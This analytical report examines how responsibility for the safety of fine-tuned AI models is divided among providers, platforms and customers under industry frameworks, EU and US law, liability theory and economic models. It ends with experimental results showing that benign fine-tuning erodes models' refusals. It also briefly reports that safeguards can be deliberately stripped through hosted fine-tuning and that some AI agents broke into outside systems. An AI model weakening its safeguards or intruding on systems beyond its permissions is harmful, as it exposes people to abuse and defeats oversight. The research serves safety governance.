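CoSAI built on an earlier table from Microsoft, which has three layers (usage, application and platform) and lists model tuning in the platform layer. Microsoft divides duties between itself and its customer according to whether the customer rents infrastructure, a platform or a finished product. This works tolerably when Microsoft can take responsibility for the model, but less well for a Llama or Qwen model on Microsoft's platform, because the table has no column for the company that did the safety training. According to CoSAI, Amazon had not published its own AI responsibility table by May 2026.

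In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released version 1.1 of its catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes "foundational or fine-tuned AI models" for others to build on. A software firm that fine-tunes a model and sells access to it would therefore take on a model provider's controls, including an independent assessment at least once a year and further assessments after significant changes, such as the deployment of a new model. A bank that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff probably falls outside the definition because it does not distribute the model.

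The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, defines "developers" to include organisations that adapt a model as well as those that create one. A developer that also runs the system is a "system operator" too. Developers must test what they release and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh testing. A customer that fine-tunes a model would therefore have a clear duty to test it, and to test it again after a large enough change. But the standard is about security, so a company could meet it by testing the model's resistance to attack without measuring how often it answers harmful requests.

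Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, a voluntary document from 2024, allocates responsibility according to how much control each party has. It cites the cloud industry's responsibility tables as a precedent and says model developers should lead the work because they know most about their models. For fine-tuning, the division of responsibility therefore depends on who hosts the job. Control seems the right basis, but the principle is too general to determine which tests a customer should run when fine-tuning on a third company's platform.

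The documents differ on who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, so a customer acting in good faith could reach a different view of its duties depending on which one it follows. ETSI treats a customer that adapts a model as a developer, and the Cloud Security Alliance treats the customer as a model provider if it also distributes the result. CoSAI leaves accountability with the original provider in its fine-tuning row but assigns everything to the customer in its table for rented infrastructure. Microsoft and Singapore divide duties according to the service or who has control.

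### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "providers". For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, the provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its July guidelines.

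Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

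Customers often can't find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, especially if the model is closed. In those cases, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

An ordinary job comes nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training compute is

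operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Suppose a customer has 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them for four epochs. The model processes 10 million tokens, so the job takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. That is roughly 1/800,000 of the threshold for models with systemic risk and 1/8,000 of the threshold for other models. To cross the higher threshold with this model, the customer would need about eight trillion tokens. LoRA takes about a third fewer operations because training doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computing per example, but even a thousandfold increase would bring the job to only about 1/800 of the higher threshold.

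If the customer knows the original model's training compute, it can just compare token counts, because the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out. Model providers typically train on trillions of tokens, and the customer becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many as the original provider did.

A customer that did cross the threshold would have to document its changes, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission limits these duties to the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The customer must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Only these additional duties include safety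 testing, so the rules for general-purpose models would not make a company that retrained a smaller model on a huge dataset check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

The guidelines also leave open who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes through a provider's interface. According to a footnote, the answer depends on the case, and control over the model's weights may be an important factor. On OpenAI's service the customer never holds the weights, so OpenAI arguably modifies the model on the customer's instructions. If so, the compute threshold doesn't matter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that further training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess those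 risks throughout that lifecycle, which might then include customers' fine-tuned versions. The Commission has not said so, and the argument is weaker on a cloud platform that hosts another company's model, because the company holding the weights did not build it.

### Compute as a measure of change

The amount of computing used to modify a model is an imperfect measure of the change, because a little computing can alter the model's behaviour a great deal. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis from Viadrina and Oxford, Hacker and Holweg call it technically incorrect to assume that a small dataset makes for an insubstantial change. They cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples starts to behave badly on unrelated requests. They also note that some modifications, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a document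 archive, involve no training.

Hacker and Holweg consider treating every fine-tuning job as substantial unless the company can show by testing that the risks have not materially changed. They argue that this would fit the Act's focus on risk, but that many customers lack the staff and skills to do such testing routinely. They prefer to keep the one-third threshold and also have the company carry out a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong. The scan is drawn from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. If the scan finds major risks, the company becomes a provider however little computing it used.

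In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a named person of a crime. Scanning the training data would have revealed the danger, because the data contained personal information about accusations. Skewed demographic data in a car insurance model is a similar case. By contrast, they say well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns.

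The test looks weakest on that last judgement when the fine-tuning is benign. If harmless examples can weaken refusals, a scan that mainly checks the data's subject matter will pass the very jobs that ordinary customers run. Measuring the model before and after fine-tuning would be more reliable. Hacker and Holweg propose two rounds of testing, in which the provider tests the base model on standard benchmarks and the customer tests the adapted model in its intended setting. But neither round clearly includes rerunning the provider's standard safety tests on the customer's version.

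The Commission set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to involve enough new data to matter for copyright. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet the criterion, but it calls the rule forward-looking and says it may revise it.

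A compute test also gives companies more certainty, because they can calculate how much compute a job will use before starting it, whereas the result of a consequence scan depends on who does it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the related compute test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the aim is to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

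The guidelines and the FAQ differ slightly, which could matter in court. The one-third figure in the guidelines only indicates a significant change, so a small fine-tuning job that transformed a model's behaviour might still count. Under the FAQ, companies become providers specifically when they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

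The rules on general-purpose models don't require most customers to test the models they fine-tune. The original provider has to do safety testing only for models with systemic risk, and a bank's chatbot that has become slightly too willing to explain a scam is unlikely to pose that kind of risk.

### High-risk uses and defective products

Under EU law, a customer's duties depend much more on how it uses its model than on how long it trains the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

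None of these depends on computing. In Hacker and Holweg's view, a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system when its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the result. A bank that fine-tunes a model on 500 examples to score loan applications would also become the provider of a high-risk system, but a bank that uses a far larger dataset to train a chatbot about opening hours would not.

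A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the system's original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Companies therefore have a reason to plan for modifications in advance. For example, if a supplier of recruitment software expects customers to fine-tune it and tests for that in the original assessment, a customer who stays within the plan may not become the provider.

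The new provider takes on many duties, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, and testing for accuracy and robustness. The original provider no longer has these duties for that system, but it must cooperate and hand over the necessary information and technical access unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider might rule out high-risk uses in its terms, which would leave the customer with a full set of testing duties and no right under Article 25 to the information that would make the testing easier.

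The EU has also delayed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. Companies that substantially modify a system or repurpose it for a high-risk use still take on a provider's duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* summarises the year's other changes, which simplify some duties for smaller organisations and extend the bans on harmful uses, such as intimate deepfakes made without consent. Neither change concerns the fine-tuning threshold.

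The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

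A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should read "substantial modification" the same way in the directive and the AI Act, so that a company that becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive.

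That reading would exempt nearly every customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model under the Commission's threshold, but fewer under Hacker and Holweg's own test. The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" raise the same difficulty as the footnote about weights. If a provider screens the data, runs the training, tests the result and serves the model, it is hard to call the modification outside its control. A provider that does more to keep customers' models safe may therefore find it harder to shift liability to those customers.

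### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the states that have legislated divide duties in different ways. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI separates developers, who build systems, from deployers, who use them. As passed, it also counts anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system as a developer. It defines such a modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed the law, so it is more useful here as an example of drafting than as a guide to current duties. Its test is close to the one Hacker and Holweg want because it looks at the risk a change creates. But the test covers only discrimination, so a customer would not become a developer just because its model lost some of its refusals.

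California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It covers companies that substantially modify a system for public use, including by retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system functions or performs. The law sets no minimum amount of computing, so a company could have to publish a summary of its fine-tuning data in California even if it is far below the EU's threshold. Like the EU's basic duties, the law requires disclosure but not testing.

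California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Its duties fall on the companies that build these models, and an ordinary customer's fine-tuning job adds almost nothing to the total.

A shorter California law, AB 316, may matter more to customers in a lawsuit. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to a company that fine-tuned a model, though the company can still argue that someone else was at fault or that it took reasonable care. The law doesn't specify whether the developer, modifier or user should pay.

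### The debate over strict liability

In the autumn of 2026, American debate turned to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay if the animal hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took. The idea gained support after a series of incidents in which AI companies' own agents broke into or interfered with outside systems.

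Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts already have the means to apply strict liability to advanced AI. Tort law imposes strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, because some of the danger remains however careful the operator is. Porcaro believes that advanced AI poses this kind of risk to digital infrastructure. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) bases its argument more on fairness, saying that the companies that expect vast revenues from AI should bear its risks instead of leaving them with society.

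Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability when advanced models are misused. It would cover users of the models as well as their makers, so customers could also be liable.

Kahn lists three drawbacks: strict liability might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last two apply directly to fine-tuning. If a company had to pay for harm caused by what others train into its downloadable weights, it might stop releasing them. A company that runs a fine-tuning service might choose to sell a finished medical or legal product, which it can test itself, rather than be liable for hundreds of customers' versions.

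Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. He thinks liability achieves little without rules suited to AI. Fine-tuning offers some support for this view. Before a court can order compensation for a harmful answer, someone has to show that fine-tuning weakened the model, which is hard to do if no one was required to test the model or keep the results.

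The case for strict liability is also much stronger for an agent that can break into computer networks than for a fine-tuned customer-service model. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, American courts consider how severe the harm could be, how common the activity is and whether reasonable care could remove the risk. Thousands of businesses use customer-service models, most of the possible harms are modest, and testing before deployment might catch many of them. Courts would probably judge such cases by ordinary negligence, asking whether the provider, the platform and the customer each took reasonable precautions. The industry frameworks could then matter more than intended, because each side's lawyers would cite the tables that assign testing to another party.

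## What economic theory says about who should carry a duty

Economists assign duties by comparing what each side would have to spend to prevent a harm with the size of the harm. This gives a clear answer when only one side needs to act. Fine-tuning is a harder case because the provider, the platform and the customer can each make a model less safe, and none of them sees everything the others do.

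### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least cost. He wanted simple rules of strict liability to replace case-by-case findings of fault. The aim, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, is to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of injuries, avoiding them, spreading the losses, and running the legal system.

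A related test, the Hand rule, comes from a 1947 American court decision. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (1998) explains that the rule compares the cost of prevention, B, with the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident, P, times the damage, L. If B is less than PL, the party that could have prevented the accident should have done so, and should pay if it didn't.

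For fine-tuning, the cheapest cost avoider depends on the task. One team at a platform can write a set of harmful requests and test every fine-tuned model on it, so that a thousand customers don't each have to learn how. Only the model provider can make the original safety training more robust. The customer is best placed to catch failures specific to its field.

The cheapest cost avoider principle works well when one side's care can replace the other's. If the platform's test catches every unsafe model, the customer doesn't need to run the same test. But when each side can prevent harm that the other cannot, the cheapest way to reduce harm is for both to act, and placing the duty on only one gives the other no reason to do so.

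### When both sides must take care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss and can't see how careful you are. It is two-sided when each party's care matters and neither can fully observe the other's. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) uses this idea to explain why warranties cover only part of a buyer's loss. Buyers can't easily see the quality built into a product, and sellers can't see how carefully buyers use it (Cooper and Ross, 1988, *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*). A full warranty would give the buyer little reason to be careful, but without any warranty the seller would have little reason to build a good product.

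Some simple algebra shows why dividing the loss can't fully solve this. Suppose the provider spends x on precautions and the customer spends y. Harm of size L then occurs with probability p(x, y), and the provider pays a share s of it. Ideally, each side would keep spending until one more dollar prevented exactly one dollar of expected harm. But the provider saves only s dollars for each dollar of harm prevented, and the customer saves only 1 − s. They therefore stop when

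provider: −s × (∂p/∂x) × L = 1

customer: −(1 − s) × (∂p/∂y) × L = 1.

With an even split, each side stops spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent two dollars of harm. If the provider bears the whole loss (s = 1), it has the right incentive but the customer has none, and no other value of s gives both the right incentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI supply chains, where several parties can reduce a harm and any party not exposed to the loss will tend to invest too little.

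Ordinary contracts don't necessarily solve the problem either. Companies that outsource their computer security have a similar problem, because the client and the security firm both have to make an effort, and often neither can see how much the other is making. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that the usual refund-based contract can't solve it.

A more promising approach is to make care verifiable. If records show whether each side ran a specified test, a contract or court can penalise the side that didn't, and the division of the loss no longer has to provide all the incentive to be careful. A platform's stored test results therefore have economic value as evidence of care, beyond the faults they reveal. No test catches everything, so some harm will occur even when both sides are careful. Tort law has traditionally placed the loss from that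 harm entirely on one party, and *Sharing Residual Liability* examines when dividing it would work better.

### Bargaining over a model that another company adapts

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled the relationship between a company that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it. They call the builder the generalist, G, and the adapter the domain specialist, D. These correspond to the model provider and the customer. The game has three steps:

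1. G and D agree on the share δ of future revenue that G will receive.
2. G pays to bring the model to performance level α₀.
3. D pays to raise its performance from α₀ to α₁.

Each player's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its costs:

U_G = δ × r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

U_D = (1 − δ) × r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Here r is the revenue, which rises with final performance, and φ₀ and φ₁ are the two players' costs. In one illustration, the players agree that G will get 80 per cent of the revenue. G brings the model's performance to 21 and D raises it to 25, which earns revenue of 25. Before costs, G receives 20 and D receives 5.

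Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, working out what D would do with any given model, then what G would do in anticipation, and finally which revenue shares both would accept. Suppose revenue equals α₁ and each player's cost rises with the square of its improvement, so that G pays c₀α₀² and D pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)². G then improves the model by δ/(2c₀), and D adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁). If c₀ and c₁ both equal 1, final performance is 0.5 however the players split the revenue. A single company that owned both businesses would raise it to 1, because it would receive the full return on each improvement. Two separate companies fall short for the same reason as the buyer and seller under a warranty.

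The main result is that the players usually share revenue, even when their costs differ greatly. If D's costs were half of G's and G, the generalist, could dictate the terms, G would keep only two thirds of the revenue, because the remaining third gives D a reason to improve the product.

When there are several specialists, Laufer and colleagues find three kinds of behaviour. Contributors improve the model, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it. A specialist free-rides if its share of the revenue already covers its fixed costs but improving the model a little would cost more than it would bring in.

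### How a rule for the specialist can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator that moves first. It sets a minimum safety level for the generalist, θ_G, for the specialist, θ_D, or for both. The players then agree on δ, G brings the model to safety level β₀, and D raises it to β₁. If either walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, only safety brings in revenue:

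U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The table gives the outcomes when r, c₀ and c₁ equal 1 and the players split the revenue evenly.

| Minimum safety level | G's contribution | D's contribution | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for D only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for D only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
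| 0.50 for G and 1 for D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Requiring the specialist (D) to ensure a minimum safety level of 0.49 lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Because D must make up any shortfall, the generalist (G) stops investing in safety. D does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of this case, the players can renegotiate their revenue shares under the rule. G then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, D's profit falls to zero, and safety still ends at 0.49.

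The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. With an even split, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs and any split that gives both players a share, some minimum below the unregulated level will reduce safety.

Rules for both players can do much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each player's profit rises by a third, which matches the result a single owner would choose. The rules also make the players' promises credible. Without them, each player would gain by quietly doing less than it had promised, so neither could rely on an agreement to reach that level of safety.

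Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the players invested in both performance and safety. The minimum backfired when it was set just below the safety level reached without regulation and applied mostly to the specialist.

### How well the models fit real services

The order of moves is realistic, since a provider trains its model before customers fine-tune it and can anticipate the rules those customers will face. Providers also earn more when customers' products succeed, although most customers pay a listed price per token instead of negotiating a share of revenue. Some existing rules are lopsided in the way that can backfire in the 2025 economic model. For example, the EU AI Act places testing duties on a bank that repurposes a model for credit scoring. In theory, such a rule backfires only if it requires less safety than the market would have produced without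 it.

The model's least fitting assumption is that the specialist can only add safety, since a customer's fine-tuning may reduce it even when the data are harmless. If fine-tuning always removed the same amount of safety, regulation could still backfire. If it removed 0.1 in the example above, unregulated safety would be 0.40, and a minimum of 0.39 for the specialist would lead G to cut its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.05. But in practice the loss may depend on the customer's data and settings and on how robust the provider's safety training was. The model leaves out robustness, though it may be the most useful thing a provider can improve.

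The economic models also leave out the platform, which can act after the customer. OpenAI and Microsoft test finished models, which makes it harder for the customer to pass on a weakened one. Both economic models assume that the players know each other's costs. The basic version of the 2025 model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but end users can't easily tell when a bank's chatbot has stopped refusing some requests.

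In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a model where one provider serves several competing firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The two models' equations suggest a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the generalist does. A minimum for the specialist forces it to fill any gap the generalist leaves, which lets the generalist cut back. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target for total safety investment and fills the provider's gap even without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing.

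The disagreement therefore depends on whether customers make up for weak safeguards when nobody requires them to. They can do that only if they measure the weakness, and fine-tuning services mostly leave such testing optional. Laufer and colleagues' assumption about this seems closer to how ordinary customers behave.

Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees in Tsoy's model, because the provider charges more to cover its new risk. But this result assumes that the two sides bargain over the firm's safety investment as well as the fee, so the provider has to be able to verify what the firm does. Under two-sided moral hazard, the provider can't verify this, and the division of liability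 then affects how much care each side takes.

Customers also become less able to hold a provider to its promises once they depend on its model. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how much to reduce harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor it. When switching costs are high, evidence of a problem gives the customer little leverage, so it monitors less and the vendor does less. In the paper's worked example, the ideal level of harm reduction is 0.60. The vendor chooses 0.23 when switching costs are very high, 0.33 when they are lower, and 0.60 when independent audits are added. In all three cases the vendor meets customers' minimum standard for openness to inspection, so a customer that checked only that standard would see no difference.

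Many fine-tuning customers are in this position, because their adapters are tied to one base model.

### Why defaults matter

A default would hardly matter if customers knew exactly what they needed and could change settings without effort or expense. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports three reasons from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein why people keep defaults. The first is inertia, which leads people to stay with what they have unless they clearly prefer something else. The second is implied advice, because people may assume that whoever chose the default had a good reason. The third is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. For example, a customer might object to losing a safety test more strongly than it would have wanted to add one.

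The difficulty of switching away from a default also matters. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, note that much research has focused on the mechanical effort of choosing another option, and propose a theory based on the cost of information. For fine-tuning, lack of information is probably the larger obstacle. Turning on a safety test might take one click, but deciding whether a model needs one requires knowing that harmless training data can weaken the model's refusals. Customers who don't know this are the least likely to turn the test on themselves, so they are the most likely to benefit if it is on by default.

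Sunstein thinks defaults may influence people more than large financial incentives do, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Tee Up Choices*. A bad default can therefore do harm. If a platform runs a narrow test by default and reports that the model passed, customers may take this as advice that they needn't test anything else.

The main objection to a universal default is that customers need different things. Laufer and colleagues note that the concerns raised by a medical screening tool may not apply to a grammar checker. A test strict enough for a hospital may block a harmless writing assistant or, as Ayala found, a classifier that needs violent examples. A platform could instead make every customer choose, but this takes time and leaves the decision to people who may not understand the risk. As a better compromise, the platform might ask what the model is for and set the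 default accordingly, with a review process for exceptions. Customers would then have some reason to describe a risky use as safe, so the platform would need to check at least some of the answers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 customers each fine-tune a model, each model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, and each unsafe model causes $100,000 of harm. With no checks, there would be 50 unsafe models on average, causing $5 million of harm.

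Each customer can run its own check, which costs $2,000 and catches every unsafe model, but only 40 per cent do. The 400 checks cost $800,000. The other 600 customers have 30 unsafe models between them, which cause $3 million of harm, so the total cost is $3.8 million.

Alternatively, the provider can check every model by default. This costs $150,000 in all and catches 80 per cent of the unsafe models. The remaining ten cause $1 million of harm, for a total of $1.15 million. If the provider's check catches a share c of the unsafe models, it is cheaper than relying on customers when

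$150,000 + (1 − c) × $5,000,000 < $3,800,000,

which means when c is more than 27 per cent. A mediocre check that covers everyone can therefore cost less overall than a perfect one that most customers skip.

Under the Hand rule, every customer should run the check, because it costs $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $5,000. But a customer that expects to pay for less than 40 per cent of the harm, perhaps because its end users bear the rest, saves money by skipping the check.

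The total for the provider's check leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting safe models. If the check also blocked 10 per cent of the 950 safe models, it would still be the cheaper option as long as each wrongful rejection cost less than about $27,900. A small project would lose well below that, but a company that has to delay a major product might lose more.

Some harms are visible only to the customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use an AI system, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain. Suppose half of the unsafe models fail in ways that only the customer can recognise, as when a lender's assistant discourages some applicants. The provider's check now catches 80 per cent of the other half, or 20 of the 50 unsafe models. The last column of the table also assumes that customers catch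 only the failures specific to their field, replacing the generous assumption that they can catch everything.

| Total cost, in millions of dollars | Provider can test for every failure | Half the failures are visible only to customers | Same, but customers catch only those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40% of customers check | 3.80 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| Every customer checks | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
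| Provider checks by default | 1.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Provider checks, and so do 40% of customers | 1.55 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Provider and every customer check | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.65 |

When the provider can test for every failure, its check alone is cheapest, and a second check by the average customer costs more than it saves. A second check may still be worthwhile for a customer with more at stake. After the provider's check, a model has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, so a customer that would cause $500,000 of harm if its model were unsafe could spend $2,000 on a second check to avoid an expected $5,000 of harm.

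When half the failures are visible only to customers, the provider's default still costs less than relying on the 40 per cent of customers who check. It would remain cheaper until about two thirds of the failures were visible only to customers. But if customers can catch every failure, the cheapest arrangement is now for all of them to check. If they can recognise only the failures in their own field, it is cheapest for the provider to test every model for general failures and for each customer to test for failures in its field.

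## Experiments on what ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Since 2023, experiments have measured how much a particular fine-tuning job changes a particular model's answers to harmful requests, with results ranging from an almost total loss of refusals to a marked improvement. These experiments can't establish what share of real customers' fine-tuned models are unsafe, so the one in twenty used in the worked example above remains an assumption.

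### How the experiments work

Researchers send a safety-trained model a list of harmful requests and have a judge decide which answers are harmful. They then fine-tune the model, repeat the test with the same requests, and measure the change in the harmful response rate.

Most lists contain a few hundred requests, in categories such as fraud, malware and hate speech. The judge is nearly always software, because a study can produce many thousands of answers. It may search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", or it may be a classifier or a large language model with written scoring instructions. Researchers also choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The model gives nearly the same answer every time at zero, but at 0.7 it may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

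A short list of test requests limits precision. If a model answers 16 per cent of 330 requests harmfully, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 330), or about 2 percentage points. Another list of the same kind could easily give 13 or 19 per cent.

### The first results, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. They collected 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful in the table.

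The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches models to answer questions about images.

| Model | Training data | Harmful response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
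| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than those in other categories, in both models and with every dataset. The Llama model generally lost more of its refusals when Qi and colleagues used smaller batches of examples or a higher learning rate than Meta recommended. Since many customers leave these settings alone, a platform's choice of defaults affects safety as well as quality.

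Both models are now obsolete, and OpenAI has since begun testing fine-tuned models before customers can use them, so these figures don't describe today's service. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately remove safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, says this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

### Newer models and specialist data

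Larger and newer models can lose safeguards too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with one epoch of training on Dolly. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B afterwards scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22, all substantially higher than before. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The high learning rate probably made the damage worse.

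Results are more mixed when models are fine-tuned on practical tasks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on school mathematics (GSM8K), science problems with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). For each task, the table shows the version that performed best, since a customer would probably choose it. The test list had 1,840 requests.

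| Harmful response rate, per cent | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| After GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| After Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| After ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| After BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Llama-1B got worse on every task, while Llama-8B changed by less than three points in either direction. Qwen-4B, the least safe model at the start, improved on three of the four tasks. The two very high figures for ARC are probably mostly measurement error, because models trained to reply with one letter also gave one-letter replies to harmful requests, and the judge marked many of these as unsafe.

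Safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then recovered, so a customer who stops early to save money could end up with a less safe model. The cause of the recovery is unknown.

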